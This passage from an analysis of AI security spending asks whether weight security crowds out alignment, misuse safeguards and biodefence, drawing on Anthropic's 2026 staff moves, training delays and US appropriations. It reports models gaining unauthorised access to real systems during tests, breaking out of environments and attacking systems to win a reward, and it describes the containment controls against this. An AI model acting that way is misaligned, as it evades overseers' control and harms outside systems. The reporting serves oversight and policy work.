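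California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, gives developers more freedom. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the copy in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these companies must publish a safety framework covering ten topics and comply with it. One topic is how the developer secures unreleased weights against theft or tampering. Others cover how it responds to catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control.

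The law sets no level of security or spending for any of these topics. A company could comply with modest security if it described its approach and followed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the fine for a company that breaks its own framework is at most $1 million per violation, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. That is small compared with the cost of slowing a large AI company, so SB 53 alone is unlikely to force much spending on security. It may even discourage precise promises, because a promise to isolate servers is easier to break than a promise to study alignment.

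### A quota for safety spending

Unlike these laws, a rule that fixed a total for safety spending could create the single budget that a developer otherwise lacks. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

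The research that Bengio and colleagues list includes overseeing models that can produce convincing but false answers, understanding models' inner workings, reducing bias, and testing for dangerous abilities. It also includes tools to defend society against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats, so some societal defences would count. Weight security is not on the list. It appears later in the paper, among the governance measures, where they say that governments must be prepared to require protection that can withstand state-level hackers.

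Read naturally, the proposal does not count ordinary weight security towards the third, but it also covers "ensuring AI safety and ethical use", and a company could argue that protecting a dangerous model does that. The argument would be especially easy to make for research into new security hardware.

Suppose a company has a $3 billion research budget and spends $1 billion of it on alignment and other listed work, only because a quota requires it. It then moves $200 million into research on weight security. If that research counts toward the quota, the company can cut the other work to $800 million and still meet the quota, so the crowding-out rate is 100%. If it doesn't count, the other work must stay at $1 billion and the money has to come from the $2 billion the company spends on capabilities.

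The definition matters even if the company buys no new security. Suppose it already spends $400 million of that $2 billion on security research for commercial reasons. If the quota includes this work, the company can relabel it as safety spending and cut alignment and other listed work to $600 million. A quota could prevent this by excluding weight security or setting a separate minimum for it. Neither rule would matter to a company that already spent well above the quota by choice.

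Other proposals define the protected work more narrowly. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. Gan also cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to reserve a minimum share of computing power for transparent safety research. Weight security would not obviously count towards either. Companies could still define these categories loosely, since, as Gan notes, it is hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable.

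### Anthropic's joint list of goals

Companies can also plan security and alignment together without a quota. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company says that many of these goals need several departments to work together, and that publishing them acts as a "forcing function" for coordination and prioritisation.

One of Anthropic's goals would support both security and alignment work. By January 2027, the company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble. The records could reveal a thief, a dishonest employee or a misbehaving model, so it would be a mistake to count spending on them as a loss to either security or alignment.

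The roadmap also records one clear case of competition for resources. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed part of its "moonshot" research into extreme security from 15 May to 30 September. It moved the resources to a broad programme of smaller security improvements, which it expected to bring greater safety benefits. Redwood's model predicts this kind of choice, but both projects were for security.

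Part of the postponed research measures how much productivity Anthropic would lose by working under extreme security. In October 2026 the company reported that it had built prototype environments for this purpose and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A developer needs such figures to compare the cost of isolation with that of other safety measures.

Also in October, Anthropic retired its only dated alignment goal and extended its main security goal to cover data centres. It said that one check on its training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and that it wanted time to decide which alignment goals were most effective. It did not cite a shift of resources from alignment to security. It admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than intended, but did not say why.

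The lack of a public goal is weak evidence that the work has no budget. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and altered goals, shows that the company also dropped data retention from its roadmap in May, just as it was starting a major project in that area. The company explained that other internal processes would keep the project moving. Alignment research could likewise be well funded without a public deadline.

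The roadmap also gives no figures for money, staff or computing power. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. The company can therefore move computing power between uses, but most of the pool may have nothing to do with safety. Gan's model assumes a developer that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. If a security project drew on these uses in proportion, only 5% of what it took would come from safety research. The shares don't come from Anthropic's accounts, but they show how a company could have one pool of resources and a crowding-out rate close to zero.

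## What gives way inside a company when security spending rises

Better security can take up a developer's money, staff time or computing power, or slow its work. The developer may have plenty of one resource and be short of another, so what security displaces depends partly on which resources it uses. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which moved staff and delayed training to improve security in 2026 and opened its accounts to investors that year.

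### Money

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed its S-1, the disclosure of finances and risks that an American company makes before selling shares to the public. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating expenses were about $17 billion. Computing power and infrastructure accounted for $8.95 billion of that. The other $8 billion or so covered everything else, including the salaries of security engineers and alignment researchers.

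No AI developer appears to publish a spending breakdown from which outsiders could calculate a crowding-out rate. Journalists covering Anthropic's IPO filing reported on customers, losses and computing contracts, but gave no figure for security, alignment or misuse safeguards. One risk warning in the filing, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic threat to humanity'*, groups "safety, alignment, and security measures" together. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) gives total operating expenses for 2025 ($12.65 billion) and the part spent on computing ($7.33 billion) from a leaked draft, but the draft was no more revealing about safety spending. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, and its chief executive later signalled that it would not go ahead with a listing.

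A shortage of cash is unlikely to force Anthropic to choose between security and alignment. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share sale in November raised another $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A hypothetical extra $1 billion a year for security would be less than 1% of what it held in June. But its deals for chips, data centres and other computing capacity could cost as much as $807 billion over about ten years, according to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express. Extra spending on security is therefore more likely to reduce spending on data centres than on alignment research.

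A list of expenses would also omit some of what safety costs. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which would put the total from these customers between about $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Some of them may have broken only commercial terms, without endangering anyone. Stricter enforcement would lose the company some of that revenue, but the loss would not be recorded as spending on misuse safeguards. Security that delays a product has the same kind of hidden cost.

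### Staff

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences, "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". Anthropic had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using AI agents on a scale that its access controls and monitoring could not handle. The main source for this account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026.

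The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers left pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks) to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers were away for two to three months, the effort took 25 to 38 years of engineering time, not counting the researchers.

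In its August post, Anthropic says that most of this work came before the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Some journalists reporting on the post connected the work with those incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the reallocation as something the company was now doing, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the 150 secondments as a new step. The earlier date fits the change to Anthropic's safety roadmap in May, when it moved resources from long-term security research to a broad programme of smaller improvements. The spring effort is therefore better evidence of what the company chooses to give up for security than of how it reacts to public embarrassment.

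Everyone whose previous work Anthropic identifies came from product development or from making models more capable. Judging by those moves alone, the crowding-out rate was close to zero. It may have been negative for misuse safeguards, which gained some of the researchers.

However, Anthropic does not say how many researchers moved, which research was displaced, or whether any of those who moved were alignment researchers. If all 150 engineers had gone to weight security, another 50 people would have had to leave alignment or other safety work for the rate to reach 25% by headcount. If only 60 of the engineers worked on weight security and the rest on reliability and privacy, 20 people leaving safety work would have been enough. Moves on that scale are possible, but nothing in the post suggests them.

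One large alignment project went ahead at the same time as the security work. In April, Anthropic also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, because some of the tasks rewarded cheating and reviewers could not keep up with the number of new ones. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the review system and the tasks' writers worked on fixing them. The company found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. Both efforts took time from people who would otherwise have been improving the models' abilities. Other alignment work may have done less well, given the shortfall in testing that Anthropic admitted in October.

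In the autumn, Anthropic made a second reallocation, moving dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were to join them, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Alignment gained staff this time, which might suggest that security did not crowd it out.

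But security and alignment were now drawing on the same group of people. Suppose management moves 100 people off capability work and sends 40 of them to security. If security had needed only 20, the other 20 might have stayed in capability work, so security took nothing from alignment. Or they might have gone to alignment, so security displaced alignment work one for one, even though no alignment researcher changed jobs. Which of these would have happened depends on whether management first decides how many people it can spare or what each project needs. Mathur does not report how Anthropic set the total or divided the people.

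In May 2024, Anthropic said that around 8% of its employees worked in security-adjacent areas, and it expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers. In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to need "roughly 5-10% of employees" in security and security-adjacent work. The 2024 share was already within that range, so the company could have met the standard's expected staffing without raising the share.

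No newer figure for security's share of staff appears to be public. thezvi cites the S-1 for a headcount of about 5,300 as of 30 September 2026. If the old range still applied, 265 to 530 of those people would work on security, and 150 borrowed engineers would be a large addition. Even a current share would not show what other work, if any, had been cut. If a company grew from 1,000 employees to 2,000 while security rose from 8% to 10% of staff, security would gain 120 people and the other teams would still have 880 more than before.

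Security also takes time from employees outside the security team. In 2024, Anthropic expected that meeting the ASL-3 standard would change every aspect of its employees' daily work, and its security staff spent considerable time with researchers trying to preserve their productivity. If new controls took 2% of the working time of 5,300 people, the company would lose the equivalent of 106 full-time jobs. Alignment researchers would lose some of that time, and more than their share if they need access to the weights more often than their colleagues.

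### Computing power

The best-known case of alignment research losing out at an AI company was over computing power and had little to do with security. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to lead work for which it had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

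Later that month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly when he left that safety had taken a back seat to products and his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed.

This evidence comes from unnamed sources and Leike, a departing manager, and OpenAI never published the team's actual allocation. Still, their accounts are consistent, and none of them blames security. Leike listed security alongside alignment among the subjects that deserved more of the company's attention. A smaller security budget would probably not have helped his team, because managers who put products first could have given the savings to products too.

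Security does use some computing power. After the July incidents, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that watch for suspicious behaviour, to detect and block models' attempts to escape from tests or training tasks. It also uses AI models to probe its systems for weaknesses. By the end of November it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues, Mathur reports, and Claude was helping to write replacements for outside software. A developer that works this way can partly replace scarce security engineers with computing power, which it already buys in huge quantities. If security accounted for 1% of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026, it would have cost about $90 million.

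Isolation may cost more than monitoring. Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more of its research into similar environments. Chips reserved for one purpose are hard to reassign when demand changes. Alignment experiments would suffer if they needed a restricted cluster that was already full, and who gets priority does not appear to be public.

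Delaying a training run frees computing power, at least for a while. Anthropic has to pay for much of its capacity whether it uses it or not, so it has a strong incentive to use the freed chips for something else, such as serving customers, alignment experiments or smaller capability projects. A security delay might therefore give alignment researchers more computing power than they would otherwise have had.

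### Speed

OpenAI gave up some development speed for security in August 2026. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability, the highest in its risk framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

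OpenAI was worried about more than theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* links OpenAI's training pauses to a July incident in which its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A rule that stops all work below a given standard of protection applies to safety research as well as product development, so an alignment experiment on Astra in a poorly protected environment would presumably have had to wait too. How much of each OpenAI stopped does not appear to be public.

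Anthropic's delays are more clearly connected to weight security. The company disclosed in its S-1 that it had delayed pretraining a new model to better protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. NDTV reported that the delay was more than a month. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next model would start in January instead of November, to allow time for both weight security and alignment. This may be the same delay or a separate one. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

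A delay, unlike money, can serve more than one project at once. Suppose security work needs six weeks before training can begin and alignment work needs four. If different people do the two jobs at the same time, training starts six weeks late, and cancelling the security work would bring it forward by only two weeks. If the developer would not have waited for alignment work alone, the security delay gives the alignment team six weeks it would not otherwise have had. The delays add up only when the same people or machines have to do both jobs, as in the earlier examples built on Redwood's safety-usefulness model.

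The security measures that cause such a delay also protect commercial property. Anthropic's secure environments should guard both its weights and its research methods, which a rival could use to build a competing model. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told investors that state-backed hackers, dishonest employees and job applicants with false identities might steal its secrets. Some of the lost time therefore belongs to the commercial part of weight security, and Anthropic might have accepted it even without any concern for the public.

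Delaying training can still hurt a company commercially. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, and Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors may not have shared this concern, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, though they could have risen for other reasons. thezvi had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The six-week delay announced in November is modest evidence against the second conclusion.

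Anthropic has also sped up overall despite the delays. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. Its progress might have been even faster without the security work.

Misuse safeguards take time too, usually at a different stage. Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Under the company's 2025 scaling policy, if a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 protection, Anthropic would pause training until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. It could then resume without the matching safeguards against misuse, which it needed only for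 deployment. That rule would give a developer short of engineers a reason to finish security first, so work on safeguards might start late.

Other rules deliberately hold back capability research. Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Mathur reports that security, alignment and safety researchers can use the model as soon as the company clears it for internal work. During the wait, they will have a better model to work with than the capability researchers they are trying to keep pace with.

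After the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic paused outside tests of how well its unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks, and briefly paused its own, while it improved the environments that contain the models. Developers rely on such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, so improving containment temporarily interrupted safety work. Both kinds of test had resumed by the end of August, but under stricter rules. Testers should now check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, let the model try to break out under close supervision, and monitor each run as it happens, which makes tests slower and more expensive. Containing a model is not quite the same as securing its weights, but stricter weight security could interrupt testing in the same way.

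### Controls that stop both thieves and models

In the spring, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the weights, which an account holds all the time instead of receiving for a particular task. The block makes it harder for a thief who breaks into a cluster to get terabytes of data out, and for a misbehaving model to attack an outside system or copy itself to one. Reducing standing access leaves fewer useful accounts for a thief to steal or a model to exploit.

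Accountants call an expense that serves several purposes a joint cost, and there is no single correct way to divide it. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on blocking outgoing traffic, and books half of this to weight security and half to controlling its own models, which counts as other safety spending. The next year it spends the same amount on the same work, but books 80% to weight security. Its accounts now show that weight security spending rose by $3 million and other safety spending fell by $3 million, a crowding-out rate of 100%.

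A more informative measure is how much each purpose adds to the cost. If the developer would have blocked outgoing traffic anyway to stop thieves, using the same block to contain its models costs nothing extra. If it then cancelled a separate $4 million containment project that the block had made unnecessary, weight security would have reduced other safety spending without making anyone less safe.

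Some controls, such as better locks and guards at a data centre, will stop some thieves but do little about a misbehaving model. The July incidents took place in an outside company's test environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic says that its internal security was not a cause. It admits that its work that spring on containing and monitoring its own agents did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

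These controls also don't change what a model tries to do. In one study, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a high score. The model it started from and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Blocking outgoing traffic might have contained the model, but only repairing the tasks would remove this cause of its behaviour, and that requires alignment staff no matter how good the company's network security is.

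## Whether government security and biosecurity money compete

A company's executives can move engineers from products to security, as Anthropic's did in spring 2026. American officials have far less freedom to move resources, because Congress decides how much each agency may spend and on what. Congress funds AI security and biodefence (protection against natural or deliberate outbreaks) through different laws.

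### Which agency and which bill

Congress controls this spending first through an authorisation act, which sets policy and defines what agencies may do, and then through an appropriations act, which provides the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) has twelve subcommittees, each responsible for one yearly spending bill. Their remits suggest which bill would most likely fund each item.

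| Item | Agency | Subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
| Research on secure chips and software, and test attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense | Defense |
| A secure data centre on a military base | Defense | Military Construction, Veterans Affairs |
| A secure data centre run like a national laboratory | Energy | Energy and Water Development |
| Testing and standards for AI models | Commerce, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Commerce, Justice, Science |
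| Vaccines, drug stockpiles and disease surveillance | Health and Human Services (HHS) | Labor, HHS, Education |

Some biodefence spending competes with AI security inside the defence budget. The Pentagon, for example, keeps its own anthrax countermeasures.

### Why money cut from one does not reach the other

Congressional leaders and appropriators try to agree on overall totals for defence and non-defence spending. Each chamber's appropriations committee then divides the totals into allocations for its subcommittees. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* has an allocation of $77.3 billion. The bill that funds HHS has $189.3 billion, according to the committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*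 (2026).

Suppose the Defense subcommittee refuses a request for $100 million to study secure AI chips. Its allocation stays the same, so it can spend the $100 million on drones or missiles instead, and the subcommittee that funds HHS gets no extra money. To give the HHS subcommittee the $100 million, the full committee would have to lower one allocation and raise the other. That would also move money from defence to non-defence spending, which would reopen the bargain over those two totals.

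Programmes funded by the same bill can compete hard for money. The Trump administration wanted to fund nearly $69 billion of defence items, including munitions, outside the annual spending bills. Senate appropriators instead put them into the 2027 defence bill and cut shipbuilding and research to make room, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request*. A new AI security programme in that bill would have competed with those items.

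Agencies cannot easily undo these choices after a bill becomes law. In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, the Senate Appropriations Committee tells them to keep each programme within the amount Congress gave it and to justify any request to move money. One provision bars the Department of Education from transferring its programme money to another agency unless an appropriations law allows it. In 2025 the department partly got round this by arranging for other agencies, including HHS, to help run its programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. Congress replied that the department had no authority to hand over its fundamental responsibilities.

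CAISI's budget shows where an increase for AI security might come from. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), reports that the administration wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. If CAISI's extra $17 million displaces anything, it would most likely be other NIST research, not a vaccine stockpile, which NIST does not have.

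### The proposed security sprint and its price

The largest public programme proposed for weight security is the "national AI security sprint" in the IFP essay. The White House would coordinate the agencies over two to three years to make SL5 possible before the country urgently needs it.

The sprint would begin with research. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically and to prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would also fund chips that resist tampering. The Commerce Department would trace the suppliers of AI hardware and software to find parts that a hostile state could interfere with. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using the methods of a foreign intelligence service, and developers would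 have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found.

CAISI, the Pentagon and the Energy Department would meanwhile study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether they could convert an existing site. They would be followed by small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train large new ones. In an emergency, these facilities could also securely house a model whose dangers became clear only after training. The government would then build full-scale SL5 data centres with private partners. It would own the centres, and the partners would help operate them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

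IFP puts the cost of this last stage at "tens of billions" of dollars and gives no figure for the earlier ones. It argues that the country should develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. Congress could therefore pay for the research, the study and perhaps the pilots without committing to the full-scale facilities.

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the main HHS office for biodefence, received $3.7 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Panel Issues $173B FY27 Military Construction-VA Bill* gives the Senate's proposed spending on all military construction and family housing. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular* reports that the administration wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, but does not describe this as security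 spending.

| Item | Amount | Fiscal year and status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $11.0 million | 2026 |
| CAISI | $28.0 million | 2027, requested |
| ASPR, all programmes | $3.7 billion | 2026, enacted |
| – development of vaccines and drugs (BARDA) | $1 billion | 2026, enacted |
| – purchase of countermeasures (Project BioShield) | $850 million | 2026, enacted |
| – Strategic National Stockpile | $1 billion | 2026, enacted |
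| Military construction and family housing | $28.6 billion | 2027, Senate bill |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | $46 billion | 2027, requested |
| Full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions | IFP's estimate |

The SL5 data centres would cost $20 billion, more than ASPR spends in five years. ASPR's spending is only a rough measure of American biodefence spending, because other agencies, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), do some of the work, and ASPR also prepares for emergencies that have nothing to do with disease.

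The $46 billion request suggests that the security itself might cost the public less than IFP's figure. If the government is going to build large AI data centres anyway, protecting them to SL5 adds only the cost difference between a secure building and an ordinary one. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of that difference.

### Where the two still meet

AI security and biodefence both fall under the overall spending limit. In September 2026, work on the 2027 bills was largely on hold because senators could not agree on the defence and non-defence totals, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). CAISI and HHS probably both draw on the non-defence total, so a larger allocation for Commerce could leave less for health.

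The overall limit matters only once AI security reaches the last stage of the sprint. At CAISI's present size, the effect on ASPR would be tiny. The bill that funds HHS provided about $195 billion in fiscal year 2026, and ASPR received 1.9% of that. If Congress took CAISI's extra $17 million entirely from this bill and spread the cut evenly, ASPR would lose about $320,000. Funding a $10 billion data centre the same way would cut ASPR's budget by about $190 million.

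Money outside the annual bills is easier to redirect. Congress can pass some spending through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and the $46 billion for AI infrastructure is part of a $350 billion reconciliation request. In ExecutiveGov's *Hurst*, a former Army under secretary says the previous year's reconciliation money gave the Pentagon more flexibility than its regular budget because Congress had not divided it into "colors of money", the categories that restrict its use.

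Several large Pentagon programmes depend on the new request. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts that if the request fails, Congress would have to rewrite much of the regular defence budget to accommodate them. AI infrastructure would then compete with missile defence and drones.

AI security and biodefence could compete directly for money in an emergency bill. Congress can label spending as an emergency and leave it out of the normal totals, as Senate appropriators propose to do with $1 billion of heating assistance in 2027. If criminals used a stolen model to start an outbreak, Congress might pass one package that paid for both vaccines and data centre security. The two would compete if negotiators fixed the total, say at $5 billion, before deciding how to divide it, but not if they reached the total by adding up what each agency needed.

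Specialists are scarcer than money at CAISI. Its $28 million would have to cover tests for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, studies of Chinese models, and assessments of how fast AI is progressing. IFP proposes that it also help with the feasibility study, advise companies on controlling access to weights, and perhaps run a laboratory for attacking AI hardware. If CAISI took on this work without more staff, it would have less time to test whether models can help make biological weapons. Congress could prevent this with a fairly small sum if CAISI could hire the staff.

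Legislators' time is also limited. Congress returned from the November 2026 elections facing a government shutdown on 11 December unless it passed more funding. It also had to finish the yearly defence authorisation act, and Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle that act and the defence spending bill at the same time. A small provision on weight security or DNA synthesis screening needs little money, but somebody has to draft it, find support for it and keep it in the final text. The same few congressional staff may handle both.

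Cheap measures can stall too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies and the government a voluntary way to exchange warnings about attacks. It expired on 30 January 2026, and Congress was still considering its renewal in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Renewal would cost very little, so lack of money probably wasn't the obstacle.

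### What Congress has done so far

Most of the AI security provisions in the latest defence authorisation act in force, for fiscal year 2026, protect the government's own systems. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for all the AI it uses, covering threats such as poisoned training data and unauthorised access. Section 1513 adds physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI the Pentagon buys, so a company that sells to the military may have to improve its protection and either absorb the cost or include it in its price.

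Section 6601 comes closest to protecting companies' weights. It directs the head of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. The NSA can presumably do this with existing staff, and developers would have to pay for any measures they adopted. All three provisions are instructions, and the Congressional Research Service lists no funding for any of them.

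The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 was unfinished in mid-November 2026. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by 15 October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Senate committee's version would require the Pentagon to set security standards for its AI agents and to plan for private data centres on military bases. It would also require briefings on using AI to detect biological threats and on whether the military has enough anthrax countermeasures. These are standards, plans and briefings rather than large new programmes, and neither security nor biosecurity seems to have lost anything to the other.

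Another Senate bill, which has not yet become law, would cover companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon. The text on GovInfo defines a "covered incident" to include the theft of model weights and cases in which a model copies its own weights out.

The House Appropriations Committee's bill would raise some biodefence funding but cut the total budgets of two agencies that receive it. The committee advertises an extra $105 million for ASPR to develop and buy medical countermeasures, and full funding for Biothreat Radar, a programme to detect new pathogens early. But R&D World reports that ASPR's total budget would fall by $44 million, because the bill also cuts $237 million from a programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies. The CDC would gain $184 million for readiness, but its total budget would fall by $1 billion.

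These tradeoffs are between different kinds of health spending. The House wanted to cut HHS by 4% overall, and it protected drugs and early detection at the expense of hospitals and other public health work. CAISI's proposed increase is far too small to explain these choices. The House and Senate versions of the health bill differ by about $20 billion, and how Congress resolves that difference will affect biodefence much more than current AI security spending does.

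### A closer substitute in the United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies security, misuse and alignment. In 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year. Its managers can move researchers between the three subjects without asking Parliament to amend a spending law.

If the institute spends £5 million more on protecting weights and its total budget stays the same, the money has to come from its other work. Most of that is also safety work, so the crowding-out rate could approach 100%. In the United States, the same could happen within CAISI, but not between the Pentagon's chip research and HHS's vaccine spending.

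Outside partners make some of the British alignment money harder to divert to security. The institute's Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers, started in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of public and private funders. A partner that gave money for alignment would probably object if the institute spent it on data centre security, and might not give again.

British biosecurity spending competes much less directly with the AI Security Institute's budget. The government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy put biosecurity spending at about £1.5 billion a year, across several departments. Even if ministers closed the institute and gave its whole budget to biosecurity, that spending would rise by only about 4%. The institute's managers could not make such a transfer, but the Treasury could when it sets departmental budgets.

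### Whether taxpayers should protect private property

The case for public money starts from the difference between what a developer loses in a theft and what everyone else loses. In the earlier worked example, the $432 million of security beyond the commercial portion would prevent expected harm worth about three times its cost, but the public won't get that protection unless someone other than the developer pays for it.

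Companies also cannot buy some kinds of protection from private sellers. A developer cannot run its own intelligence service, grant security clearances or lawfully collect secrets about the foreign spies who are targeting it. Gekker and colleagues surveyed more than 20 experts from industry, government and other fields. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority and public-private partnerships on AI security as the sixth. Deterrence also protects companies' property, but it works through threats of retaliation that only a government can credibly make.

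Opponents can accept that the public has an interest in weight security and still deny that it should pay for it. Governments usually make a factory clean up its own pollution, even though the neighbours benefit. Mitch and colleagues describe how this could work for AI. A law would set security standards for the riskiest developers, and inspectors would check compliance and could suspend a company's operations. Developers would bear most of the cost, and a company with reserves as large as Anthropic's could afford much of it.

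A subsidy can also pay for security a company would have bought anyway. If the government covered the full $532 million in the worked example, $100 million would replace the developer's own spending. The security bought with the other $432 million would also save the developer some money, so a government that knew all the figures could get the same security by offering about $295 million. But only the developer knows roughly what it would have spent, and it has an incentive to understate the amount. It might also postpone security work while it waits to see whether it will get a subsidy.

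Supporters of public money reply to the pollution comparison that a factory can buy a filter, but no developer can yet buy an SL5 data centre, so a law requiring SL5 tomorrow would amount to a ban. They add that an American law would not protect weights held by a developer in another country, whereas the results of public research could be useful there too.

This answer is convincing for research, intelligence and the first few facilities. It is much weaker for routine protection at companies that can already afford it. Paying for the first group and requiring the second would avoid most of the waste, though legislators would still have to decide where routine protection ends. (Special charges on developers are another way to raise the money.)

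IFP's plan for government ownership could also reduce the subsidy. If developers paid rent that covered the full cost of an SL5 data centre, taxpayers would be lending money rather than giving it away. IFP does not propose a rent. Setting one would be difficult because, if it were too high, developers could stay in ordinary buildings and leave the public with an expensive, empty data centre.

The Pentagon already faces a version of this problem with the private data centres it wants on military land. A House proposal would bar it from leasing the land to developers who use equipment with components made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Developers would then have to pay for a more secure supply chain. But an Army official quoted in Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026) warned that such barriers would "drive them away" from secure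 federal land, and the companies might then build somewhere less well guarded.

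## Whether philanthropic funders face a real choice

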